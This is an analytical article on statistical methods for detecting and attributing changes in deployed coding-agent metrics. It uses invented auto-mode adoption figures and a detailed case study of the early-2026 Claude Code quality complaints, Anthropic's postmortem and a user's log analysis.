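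Other results are weaker. In one study in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), detectors limited to a 5% false-alarm rate found at most 6.7% of the changes, barely better than chance. A CUSUM rule developed on one model found 6 of 18 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target, but the model's error risk passed the limit at step 280 and the alarm didn't come until around step 500.

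A threshold from another product may not work on a company's own series. The company can test a detector by adding artificial shifts of one, two and three points to a quiet period and counting how many the detector finds.

### From a date to a cause

The rise after week 4 in the invented series could come from a new default mode, a logging update or a sudden change in the mix of users. Each method in this section returns the same date, size and p-value in all three cases, so none can distinguish a behavior break from a measurement break.

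The estimated break date is often too imprecise to identify a single event. For a change in the average, Hansen's lecture gives a 95% confidence interval that extends either side of the estimate by 11 times the noise variance divided by the square of the shift. With a daily correlation of 0.5, the analyst has to triple the variance, from 4 to 12, so the interval for the 1.8-point shift is about 41 days either side. An interval centered on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers, would also include auto mode's general release in July and the cut in weekly limits in September. For a five-point shift, the interval is about five days either side. Collecting more months of data would barely narrow the interval, because the values closest to the break carry most of the information about its date.

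Scientists who monitor ozone have the same problem when a station replaces its instruments. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) recommends that they rule out new instruments and incompatible data as the cause of a break, and look at nearby stations if they can't find a cause. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to a nearby station is the same measure taken from different software. If the auto-approve share jumps in the terminal but not in the desktop app, the analyst can look for changes that affected only the terminal, though these could be changes in either logging or behavior.

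Li's experiments include a more direct check for changes in the rater. The current rater regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items. Users and agents can't affect these old items, so a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the rater. With a set of 200 items and one rescored for every five new items, the check detected the change of rater version in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, typically after about 500 new items. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

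Too little rescoring can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the rater harsher, the setup with less rescoring wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised an alarm long before the monitor on the fixed items did.

A company that only wants to know whether the rater has changed doesn't need human labels. It can have the rater score the same transcripts again and compare the new scores with the original ones. To check the logging code, it can replay a scripted session every day with recorded model responses and fixed waiting times. If the logged turn lasts 12 minutes on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, the logging caused the difference.

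## Estimating the size of a break without overlap

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers on 14 August 2026. Without a randomized holdback group, an analyst has to estimate what the auto-approve share on those plans would have been that September under the old default. The estimate has to come from either the earlier trend on the same plans or users who kept the old default.

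### Projecting the old trend

Suppose the auto-approve share on the three plans averages 30% in the six weeks before the switch, rising by one point a week, and 72% in the six weeks after it. (The dates are real, but the shares are invented.) The average rises by 42 points, but some of that rise would have happened without the switch.

Interrupted time series regression estimates how much. It adds a term to the step model so that the slope can change too:

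y_t = a + b·t + d·S_t + g·t·S_t + e_t

Here t counts weeks from the switch, so it is −1 in the last week of the old default and 0 in the first week of the new one. S_t again goes from 0 to 1 at the switch.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share that the old trend projects for week 0 | 33.5% |
| b | Weekly rise under the old default | 1 point |
| d | Jump in week 0 | 31 points |
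| g | Extra weekly rise under the new default | 2 points |

The analyst extends the old trend, a + b·t, past the switch and compares it with the actual share. In week 0 the projected share is 33.5% and the actual share is 64.5%, a gap of 31 points. By week 5 the shares are 38.5% and 79.5%, a gap of 41 points. The gap in any week is d + g·t. It averages 36 points over the six weeks, so the old trend accounts for the other six of the 42 points.

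The meaning of d depends on where t starts. Lopez Bernal and colleagues count time from the beginning of the series, whereas *The performance of interrupted time series designs* recommends centering it on the date of the change. If an analyst numbers the twelve weeks from 1 to 12, the fitted lines stay the same, but the step coefficient is 17 instead of 31 because it now measures the gap between the two lines at week zero of the new numbering, seven weeks before the switch.

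Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise choosing the shape of the effect in advance, because an analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to mistake noise for an effect. For a new default, a jump followed by a climb is a reasonable choice, since some people drop their old settings only gradually. But at three points a week, the share in the example would pass 100% in week 12, so the climb can't last, and g describes only the first six weeks.

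The baseline is only six weeks long. If each weekly figure has independent noise of one point, the standard error of the 36-point average is about 1.5 points, mostly because the slope of the old trend is uncertain. Twenty weeks of earlier data would cut it to about 0.7 points, but would reach back to 27 March and include most of the staged rollout of auto mode, so earlier breaks would partly shape the "old trend". The shorter baseline is probably better here, although it too includes a release, the general one on 10 July.

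### Why a date is a weak dividing line

A regression discontinuity study compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If students need 80 points for a scholarship, a researcher can compare those who scored 79 with those who scored 80. With more students, the researcher can compare students closer to the cutoff, where the two groups differ in little except the scholarship.

In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, the economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson object that studies using a date as the cutoff often get more data only by including periods further from that date, when other things had changed. Data from neighboring days are also correlated, and the effect on the first day may differ from the effect a month later.

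A coding agent with many users can supply thousands of sessions in a single day, so the window around a change can be narrow. Diebold (2017), in a reply to Hausman and Rapson, makes a similar point about financial data, where narrow windows make it comparatively easy to attribute a break to an event. Wide windows require a model that describes both periods well enough to rule out other causes.

Neither a short nor a long window works well for the August switch. A one-week window gives 31 points, but it misses the later climb to 41 and overrepresents people who use Claude Code every day. A six-week window includes the climb, but it also includes other product changes. Anthropic's changelog has entries on 12 of the first 15 days of September. One change introduced a new default version of the Fable model, and another reversed a recent change that had made some search commands trigger permission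 prompts even in auto mode.

Hausman and Rapson's last objection is that people may act on the cutoff in advance. A researcher can look for this in test scores by checking whether suspiciously many students scored exactly 80, but there is no equivalent check for time because every date occurs once. Users may well act early. Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August and stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the classifier's extra tokens the same day, so some people probably switched that week.

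If those early switches raised the share by three points in the last week before 14 August, they would tilt the fitted trend upwards, and the estimated effect would fall by about three points, from 36 to 33. Leaving out the week of 7–13 August solves this, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new default from that of the free classifier, which may have made people more willing to keep auto mode.

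Analysts can also compare results from several windows and use standard errors that allow for correlation between days. A reversal is even more useful, because the effect should disappear when the change does, as in designs that Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe. For example, Anthropic briefly switched some headless sessions to auto mode. If the auto-approve share in those sessions rose by 20 points on 29 September and fell by 20 when Anthropic reversed the change on 16 October, an unrelated trend would be an unlikely explanation.

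### Adding a comparison group

Enterprise customers kept the old default after 14 August. An analyst can use their sessions to estimate how much the share would have changed on the other plans without the new default, a method called difference-in-differences. The Enterprise figures are invented too.

| Plan | Six weeks before | Six weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 30% | 72% | +42 points |
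| Enterprise | 28% | 33% | +5 points |

The estimated effect is 42 − 5 = 37 points, close to the 36 points from the trend projection. This estimate relies on a different assumption, that the share on Pro, Max and Team would otherwise have risen by the same five points as on Enterprise. The groups don't need to start at the same level.

The main benefit is that changes affecting both groups equally cancel out. In September, for example, Anthropic fixed a bug that had made Claude Code ask permission for harmless commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, during long sessions. If the bug lowered the auto-approve share by one point in both groups, the estimate is still 37. However, a one-time prompt that Anthropic added on 1 September appeared only in auto mode, before Claude first read a file outside the working folders. It would have affected the switched plans more, so its effect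 doesn't cancel out.

The comparison is also more precise than the trend projection. With the same weekly noise as before, its standard error is about 0.8 points, roughly half as large, because the analyst doesn't have to extend a slope estimated from six data points. But this standard error covers only week-to-week noise. Two groups can also drift apart for reasons that last for months, and logging more sessions won't reduce that uncertainty.

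A group that keeps an old rule can still be a poor comparison if its other terms change at the same time. Copilot's annual subscribers kept request-based billing in June 2026, but GitHub raised the number of requests it counted for using models on the day the rule changed for others.

### Checking the Enterprise comparison

The first check is whether the two groups moved together before August. In the example, the share on the switched plans was rising by one point a week. If the Enterprise share was rising by only half a point a week, the groups would have moved another three points apart by the later period, which is centered six weeks after the earlier one. The estimate would then be 34 points instead of 37. A chart of the weekly gap between the groups makes such drift easy to see.

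Similar problems appear in real data. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared software projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that hadn't. In the 117 projects that had already used AI code editors, code complexity was 43% higher on average after adoption than the comparison predicted. But it was already significantly higher than predicted two months before adoption, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues found no sustained differences in earlier trends across their measures, but they call the isolated differences "concerning".

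Customers who reach Claude Code through other companies' cloud services also kept the old default in August, but their earlier trends make them particularly hard to use in the comparison group. Anthropic first offered them auto mode in early June, and only if they changed a setting to enable it (Anthropic, 2026). Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that a July release removed this step and also gave them a new default model, Opus 4.8. These changes may still have been raising their auto-approve share in August. Counting that rise as normal growth would make the estimated effect too small.

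On the switched plans, the 30% includes people who had already chosen auto mode. They don't bias the estimate if their share would have stayed steady. But the 37 points measure what the new default added in August, when the keenest users had already switched over the previous months. The same change in April might have had a larger effect.

The two groups could diverge even if Anthropic had changed nothing, if the kind of work changes in one of them over the period. For example, many Pro subscribers might be students who return from their holidays in September with short exercises, while Enterprise customers keep working on the same code. Comparing similar tasks within each group would help, as long as the new default doesn't itself change which tasks people assign. The September cut in subscribers' weekly limits may also have affected the two groups differently. If so, ending the analysis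 on 13 September would leave a cleaner window of one month.

Administrators can change the default in either group. Anthropic let Enterprise administrators turn on auto mode for everyone before the official switch. An organization that did this in late August biases the estimate, but one that did it in June does not, because its auto-approve share is high in both periods. If organizations with 4% of Enterprise sessions turned it on just after 14 August and their auto-approve share rose by 50 points, they would add two points to the Enterprise average. Without them, the Enterprise rise would have been three points and the estimate 39.

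Some Team organizations weren't switched because they had pinned their defaults. Some new users also missed the switch at first, because their first session started in Manual mode instead of auto mode, which Anthropic's *Changelog* lists as fixed in late August. The 37 points are therefore an average over everyone on the switched plans, including people who didn't get the new default.

The estimate also depends on whether the analyst assumes the groups would have moved in parallel in percentage points or in log-odds. Subtracting percentage points gives an effect of 37 points. On the log-odds scale, the projected share without the switch is 35.2% and the effect is 36.8 points. The two results are close because the groups started at similar levels. If the Enterprise share had gone from 5% to 10%, subtraction would still give 37 points, but the log-odds method would give only about 25. The size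 of the effect is therefore much more uncertain when the comparison group starts at a very different level.

The comparison lasted only about six weeks, until auto mode became the default on every plan in the terminal and VS Code. If the Enterprise share then rises to 65% and the share on the other plans reaches 74%, the same calculation gives 44 − 37 = 7 points. An analyst who didn't know about the second switch might conclude that the effect had nearly disappeared. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* ties the second switch to version 2.1.283, so companies that delay updates keep the old default for longer. But those companies may also be more cautious about permissions than other customers.

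### Building a comparison from several series

A single comparison group may not match the switched plans well. A synthetic control is a mix of several unaffected series, weighted to follow the affected series as closely as possible before the change. For example, customers who pay through Anthropic's own API also kept the old default in August. Suppose their auto-approve share averaged 33% before the switch and 36% after it. A mix of 60% Enterprise and 40% API averages 30% before, the same as the switched plans, and 34.2% after. The estimated effect is 72 − 34.2 = 37.8 points.

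Matching two averages is easy, so a real synthetic control should also follow the weekly rises and falls. The traditional version requires the weights to be positive and add up to one.

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, drop that limit and add a component for whatever the comparison series can't explain. A simple version is:

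y_t = μ_t + β₁·x₁_t + β₂·x₂_t + e_t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the comparison series, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, and μ_t is a level that can drift a little each week. The full model can include a trend and weekly or yearly cycles. It also averages over different sets of comparison series, so an analyst with dozens of candidates doesn't have to choose one set.

The analyst fits the model to the period before the change, then uses the later values of the comparison series to simulate many paths the affected series could have taken if the change had not happened. Subtracting these paths from the actual series gives a range of possible effects for each week. The range widens over time because the drifting level becomes harder to predict.

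Brodersen and colleagues at Google tested the method on a six-week advertising campaign for which they already had a result from a randomized experiment. The campaign ran in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random within matched pairs.

| Method | Extra clicks | Increase, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| Model using the areas without ads | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
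| Model using only searches related to the industry | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |

The last row is the most encouraging for a company without a holdback group, because it uses no data from the randomly chosen areas without ads. The model also found no significant effect in the areas where the ads hadn't run. But this evidence comes from one campaign with a fairly large effect, and the model's intervals are nearly six times as wide as the interval from the randomized comparison. In simulations, the method missed increases of 1% or less about 90% of the time.

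Applying this to a coding agent is harder because the comparison series must be unaffected by the change. When a new default removes permission prompts, turns may get longer, users may interrupt more often, and the agent may make more tool calls, so we can't use these series to estimate what the auto-approve share would have been without the change. Enterprise sessions aren't fully separate either, since someone who gets used to auto mode on a personal Pro plan may turn it on at work. Brodersen and colleagues warn that such spillover makes an effect look smaller than it is.

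Series from outside the product are safer, but they may not help much in predicting approvals. Searches for programming terms fall at Christmas, as Claude Code use probably does, but they won't necessarily follow the share of sessions that run without human approval. For most changes inside one product, two or three groups that got the change later are probably more useful than a long list of loosely related series.

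### Following the same users or keeping the mix fixed

A growing user base can hide a break completely. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a hypothetical product with the same growth, newcomers account for 40% of sessions before a change and auto-approve 20% of them. Experienced users account for the other 60% and auto-approve 40% of theirs, so the overall auto-approval share is 32%.

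The change raises the share by four percentage points in both groups, to 24% for newcomers and 44% for experienced people. Meanwhile, half of the original newcomers become experienced, and everyone who joins is a newcomer. If everyone has the same number of sessions and nobody leaves, newcomers now account for 60% of sessions. The overall share is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 44 = 32%, the same as before.

| Calculation | Before | After | Change |
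|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| All users, reweighted to the old mix | 32% | 36% | +4 points |
| Original users only | 32% | 40% | +8 points |

Reweighting applies the old proportions to the new shares, which gives 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 44 = 36%. In this example, it recovers the true break of four points. Following only the original users also removes the effect of growth, but these users have gained experience. Experienced users now account for 80% of the group's sessions, which adds another four points to the estimate.

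Both checks have weaknesses. A fixed group leaves out people who quit, and those who stay may like the agent more and supervise it less. Reweighting corrects only for traits that the company records, and people who sign up during an advertising campaign may differ from earlier newcomers in other ways. The analyst should also use traits measured before the change. If an analyst reweights by task length and the new default leads people to assign longer tasks, the reweighting removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

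For the August comparison, the company should assign each user to the plan they had before the 7 August announcement. Otherwise, a keen auto mode user who moves from Pro to Enterprise in September would lower the Pro group's share and raise the Enterprise group's.

### What to report

When several methods are defensible, reporting a single number overstates certainty. In the August example, the trend projection gives 36 points, the Enterprise comparison 37 and the synthetic control 37.8. An analyst could report an effect of 36 to 38 points over the first six weeks, alongside the result for each method. Methods will rarely agree this closely on real data. Even in the fairly clean study of Italy's smoking ban, allowing for extra noise widened the interval for the fall in hospital admissions from 7.5–13.6% to 4.7–16.1%. Adjusting for the seasons moved the estimate from 10.6% to 11.5%.

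The range across methods reflects only the uncertainty from choosing a method. All three estimates include any effect of making the classifier free, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the jump came from the default alone.

Placebo dates show how large an estimate the same calculation produces when the default hasn't changed. With weekly data from 2 January 2026, an analyst could pretend that the switch happened on each of the 20 Fridays from 13 February to 26 June and repeat the Enterprise comparison each time. The last of these windows ends just before the August announcement. If the placebo results range from −4 to +6 points, an estimate of 37 is far outside that range, but an estimate of 5 for a smaller change would fall within it.

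Those 20 results are not fully independent, because each uses twelve weeks of data and only two such windows fit into the period without overlapping. Many of the windows also include real product changes, such as the first preview of auto mode. This makes the test stricter, because it shows how far ordinary updates can push the two groups apart.

Brodersen and colleagues also suggest using an invented past date to find out how large an effect must be to stand out. A company can do this before a launch. If it expects a jump of three points but could only detect one of more than eight, it needs a holdback group.

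Each estimate should come with a dated list of the changes the analyst considered, showing which version, plans and interfaces each change affected and the likely direction of its effect. The public changelog is a good start, but Anthropic can also turn features on or off without a new version by using feature flags, which are settings that Claude Code fetches from the company's servers. Anthropic's own list should therefore record when it changed each flag and for whom.

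## Several changes at once in Claude Code, February to April 2026

In early 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless and needed constant correction. The case is a good test of attribution because it is unusually well documented. One heavy user published an analysis of nine weeks of his logs, the head of Claude Code replied publicly, and Anthropic released a postmortem on 23 April. But at least six changes had reached users in about ten weeks, some only a day or two apart.

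| Start in 2026 | Change | End |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6, so the model decides how long to reason | – |
| 3 or 4 March | Default reasoning effort drops from high to medium | 7 April |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code hides reasoning text on screen and in local logs, in stages | – |
| 6 March | For many requests, cached prompts expire after five minutes instead of an hour | – |
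| 26 March | A bug deletes earlier reasoning in some sessions | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction tells the model to write less | 20 April |

The February date comes from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. The dates for the hidden text come from the user's logs. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post for developers, reports the cache change, and Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers the rest. Cherny dates the effort cut to 3 March, while the postmortem gives 4 March. The one-day difference matters because the next change began on 5 March.

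The list is also incomplete. For example, before the April fixes, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a million-token context window by default on Max, Team and Enterprise plans in version 2.1.75. In late March, it also tightened peak-hour limits and released the first preview of auto mode.

### Whose logs and whose complaint

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository on 2 April, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post connected her to the account that filed it.

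The numbers come from Ben Vanik, who works on the same compiler project, IREE. His copy of the analysis is benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, credit the analysis to Laurenzo, but Vanik says Claude produced it from "my extensive data". Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaints are about, wrote the text. That is a reason to be wary of its interpretations, but less so of its simple counts, which need little judgement.

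The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects, between 30 January and 1 April. Most of Vanik's January logs were already gone, so the "good" baseline is only two weeks long. The interrupt rate rose in every period after that:

| Period | Interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | Implied tool calls | Implied interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 0.9 | 16,400 | 15 |
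| 13 February–7 March | 1.9 | 108,800 | 207 |
| 8–23 March | 5.9 | 96,900 | 572 |
| 24 March–1 April | 11.4 | 12,700 | 145 |

Vanik publishes only the interrupt rates, but the counts can be estimated from his other tables. In the first period, the agent made 72 edits to files it hadn't recently read. These were 6.2% of all edits, and edits were 7.1% of tool calls, so there were about 16,400 calls and, at the published rate, about 15 interrupts. If interrupts are independent, a count of 15 gives a 95% interval for the rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per thousand calls. The rise is far too large to be chance, but the true ratio could easily be 8 or 20 instead of the "12x" in the analysis.

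### What the user changed

Vanik also changed how he worked in March. In February he had run one to three sessions at a time. In early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, then switched to closely supervised single sessions when the results disappointed him. Running more agents with the same amount of attention should lower the interrupt rate, because one user has more tool calls to watch. Returning to close supervision should raise it, even if the agent makes no more mistakes. Some of the late rise is therefore probably due to his loss of trust in the agent.

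Vanik also installed a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. If the agent's last message contains a phrase such as "should I continue", the script makes the agent keep working. The analysis counts 173 of these events after 8 March and none before. The hook apparently didn't exist before 8 March, since Vanik wrote it in response to the problem, yet the analysis treats the zero as proof of earlier good behavior. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would give a real baseline.

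The hook also changes the autonomy series by making turns longer and preventing some of Claude's own stops. A user who is happy for the agent to stop may therefore have to interrupt it.

Prompts per session fell from 35.9 before 8 March to 27.9 after it. It is hard to tell from this whether autonomy rose or fell, because an agent that needs less help and a user who gives up sooner both produce fewer prompts. The fall may also just reflect a larger number of sessions. Vanik sent almost the same number of prompts in February (5,608) and March (5,701), and spreading a fixed number of prompts over 29% more sessions would produce the whole fall. It is also unclear what counts as a session. It can't be a session file, because 18,000 prompts across 6,852 files is fewer than three per file.

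One of the most quoted figures is an 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March. The February total is 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, but every prompt needs at least one request. The February record must be incomplete or use a different count, so the 80-fold figure isn't reliable.

### Reduced reasoning, hidden reasoning or the effort default

According to the analysis, the cause was a cut in how much the model reasons, which was no longer visible once Anthropic hid the reasoning text. In Vanik's logs, the share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March. Counting hidden blocks as empty would produce a break in the measurements. If the true average stayed at 600 characters, the recorded average would be about 250 on 8 March and zero from 12 March.

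Vanik avoided this mistake by estimating the length of missing text from each block's signature, a coded string that stays in the log after the text disappears. Signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 blocks that had both.

| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning |
|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1–5 March | 560 |
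| From 12 March | 600 |

Cherny replied that hiding the text was "a UI-only change" and did not affect the reasoning. He suggested that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis. The estimated length had already dropped by two thirds before Anthropic hid any of the text, which supports his main point but also means that missing text can't explain that drop.

Cherny offered two other causes, adaptive thinking and the lower effort default, and later called the problem "a fairly clear default effort issue". The effort cut came in March, so it can't explain a fall by late February either. Adaptive thinking and Opus 4.6 itself, which came out on 5 February, both fit the timing.

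Vanik's estimates also cast doubt on his explanation. Reasoning was about as long in early March as after 12 March, yet the interrupt rate rose from 1.9 to 5.9 and then 11.4. If shorter reasoning were the only cause, most of the rise in interrupts should have come in February. Users may have taken a few weeks to notice the shorter reasoning, or something else may have changed in March.

The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The median signature length differed between the best and worst hours of the day by a factor of 2.6 before 8 March and 8.8 afterwards. The increase comes from two hours with little data, 1 a.m. (13 blocks) and 6 a.m. (50 blocks), which had the longest and second-longest medians after 8 March. Without them, the factor after 8 March is also 2.6.

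Hiding the text could also have changed how often people interrupt, even if the model worked as before. One user told Cherny that he stops Claude when he sees it reasoning in the wrong direction. Another had a program that pressed escape whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared in the reasoning. Both would interrupt less, or later, once the text was gone. This would be a behavior break caused by a display change. The interruption rate went up in Vanik's logs, so other causes must have outweighed any such effect.

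Later the same day, Cherny looked at five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all requested high effort. He wrote that the turns with invented facts had "zero reasoning emitted", and that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning. He recommended turning adaptive thinking off for now. The user did so and reported similarly poor results.

### What the postmortem confirmed

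Anthropic confirmed three causes: the effort default, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the instruction to write less. Its postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking or the hidden text as a cause.

None of the three confirmed causes began before March, so they don't explain the February decline in Vanik's nine weeks of logs. The instruction to write less came two weeks after his logs end, and the bug overlaps only their last seven days. For most of March, only the effort default could have affected him. It wouldn't have applied if he had chosen a higher effort setting himself, and the published tables don't show which setting each session used.

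The deletion bug seems unlikely to explain what Cherny saw in the five transcripts, although *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that it may. The bug removed old reasoning from later requests, whereas Cherny described turns in which the model produced no reasoning. The user also dated the decline to between 20 and 23 March, based on messages he had sent to his team, and the bug didn't begin until 26 March.

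The same post makes a similar mistake about the cache. Sean Swanson, another user, had examined 119,866 API calls and found that every cached prompt lasted an hour until 5 March, but that from 8 March most lasted five minutes. After the postmortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* attributes these measurements to the deletion bug, which did cause extra cache misses. But the bug started almost three weeks after the shift, which an Anthropic employee had already said was intentional. Cache misses matter for an autonomy series because they use up a subscriber's allowance faster, which can cut long runs short.

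### A break search on ten weekly ratios

Vanik gives interrupt rates only for periods he chose himself, so looking for a break requires another series. The best available is the number of files the agent reads per edit. This ratio measures how the agent works more than its autonomy, but it is weekly and its fall is central to the complaint.

The search below tries every possible break date, using the logarithm of the ratio so that a fall from 20 to 10 counts the same as a fall from 4 to 2. Without the logarithm, the first week alone would determine the result.

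| Week starting | Reads per edit | Squared error with a break after this week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | 1.80 |
| 2 February | 6.3 | 1.79 |
| 9 February | 5.2 | **1.60** |
| 16 February | 2.8 | 2.55 |
| 23 February | 3.2 | 2.79 |
| 2 March | 2.5 | 3.30 |
| 9 March | 2.2 | 3.85 |
| 16 March | 1.7 | 4.66 |
| 23 March | 2.0 | 5.05 |
| 30 March | 1.6 | – |

With no break, the error is 5.67. The best split falls between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, with typical ratios of 8.9 before and 2.2 after. The split comes more than two weeks before the effort cut and the hidden text. An immediate effect of adaptive thinking would have appeared a week earlier, but the user may have updated or changed models late.

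The evidence for a sudden step is weak, though. A straight line on the same log scale, falling by about 21% a week, has an error of 1.27, lower than that of any single break, and fitting it requires no search for the best date. The series may simply have declined throughout.

The logs begin on Friday 30 January, so the first week's ratio of 21.8 is based on only three days. Leaving that week out makes the mid-February date somewhat clearer. A split there has an error of 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the next best split, which falls after the week of 23 February. But a straight line still fits better, with an error of 0.23.

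A second search, within the seven weeks from 16 February, finds another step after the week of 2 March, when the typical ratio drops from 2.8 to 1.9. The drop is close in time to the effort cut, the hidden text and the cache change, and also to Vanik's move to many parallel sessions. New projects may need less reading of old code. Again, a line fits slightly better than a step (an error of 0.07 compared with 0.09).

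Ten data points from one person are not enough to settle this. But they are evidence against any explanation whose cause begins in March, including Cherny's first one, because more than half of the fall on the log scale had happened by mid-February.

### Why the March changes are inseparable

A regression could give each March change its own step:

y_t = a + d₁·S₁ + d₂·S₂ + e_t

Here S₁ changes from 0 to 1 when the default effort drops, and S₂ changes from 0 to 1 when Claude Code hides the text. In weekly data, an analyst might set both to 0 through the week of 2 March and to 1 from the week of 9 March. The two variables are then identical, and the data determine only the sum d₁ + d₂. If interrupts rise by 4 per thousand calls, effects of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 6 and −2 all fit equally well. Many statistics programs drop one of the variables, which attributes the whole rise to the other.

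Even daily data may not separate the effects of two changes made close together. Suppose the interrupt rate has independent daily noise with a standard deviation of 1 per thousand calls, and there are 30 days of data before the first change and 30 after the second. If the changes are one day apart, the standard error is about 0.26 per thousand calls for the combined effect but 1.02 for each separate effect, because only one day of data falls between them. With 14 days between the changes, the standard error for each separate effect falls to 0.32. More data from April would barely reduce the separate errors for changes a day apart.

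Reversals can help separate the effects of these changes. For example, the default effort went back up on 7 April while the text stayed hidden. Vanik's logs stop six days too early to show this. Even a complete series would have only three days, 7 to 9 April, with the deletion bug but without the medium default. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug, so people who updated late had it for longer. Opus 4.7, a new effort level and the instruction to write less all arrived on 16 April.

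A regression with a separate step for each change also assumes that the effects add up, so it would miss any interaction between them. According to Anthropic, an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so the bug's effect depended on that change. The postmortem doesn't specify whether this was the March change that hid the text.

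### Data that could separate them

Anthropic has data on many users, and the changes didn't reach all of them.

| Change | Possible comparison |
|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | Users who stayed on Opus 4.5 or switched adaptive thinking off |
| Medium effort | Users who had already fixed their effort at high, or who rejected medium when first asked |
| Hidden reasoning | Sessions on the same day that still showed the text |
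| Deletion bug | The same users' sessions without an idle hour |
| Instruction to write less | Users who supply their own system prompt |

The effort comparison is probably the most useful. Claude Code showed users the new default in a dialog, and Anthropic found that most kept medium even after several design changes made the setting easier to see. Users who overrode the default still got the hidden text, the cache change and the bug. If interrupts rose by 3 per thousand calls among users on the default and by 2 among those who had already fixed the setting at high, the effort cut would account for about 1 of the 3. Users who raised the setting weeks later because of bad results would make a poor comparison, since that group is selected for bad results.

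Other models can serve the same purpose. The effort cut and the bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so sessions on Opus 4.5 show what happened without either. One user in the Hacker News discussion gave Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the same planning task at high effort. Opus 4.6 took twice as long and produced an unusable plan. This was a single run, and notes saved from an earlier failed attempt may have influenced it, but running the same test on a few hundred tasks would help show what happened in February.

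Vanik's own logs may be enough for a rough estimate of how hiding the reasoning text affected interrupts. On 8 March, some of his reasoning blocks were hidden and others weren't. If Claude Code chose at random which sessions had hidden reasoning, he could compare interrupt rates between the two groups on that day, with the same user, model and workload. There were only about 36 interrupts a day in that period, so only a large difference would be visible.

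The deletion bug started only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so it affected users very unevenly. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and thought he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Someone who finishes each job in one sitting would never have encountered the bug. Old sessions may have more interruptions anyway, so an analyst should check whether the gap in interruptions between old and new sessions widened on 26 March and narrowed again after the fix.

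### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Not all of its staff were using the public version of Claude Code, and neither staff use nor the company's evaluations (standard sets of test tasks) reproduced the problems.

The deletion bug was particularly hard to find, and identifying its cause took over a week. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, but a test that runs without a break never reaches the idle hour. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce, and the display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

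In tests of the effort cut, medium effort scored slightly lower but responded much faster. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. An evaluation that scores finished tasks doesn't measure how often a person would have stepped in along the way, so a small fall in the score could accompany a large rise in interrupts.

The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If the success rate falls from 70% to 67%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop requires about 3,700 independent runs with each prompt. With 200 runs each, the chance is about one in ten.

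This is also the best attribution in the case, because the model and tasks stayed the same while one line changed. The end date is less certain, since InfoQ reports that one user still found the instruction in the system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal.

Anthropic has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, and it wants more of its staff to use the public version. If it chooses the early users at random and logs who they are, users who don't yet have the change will serve as a comparison group the next time it reduces the model's effort.
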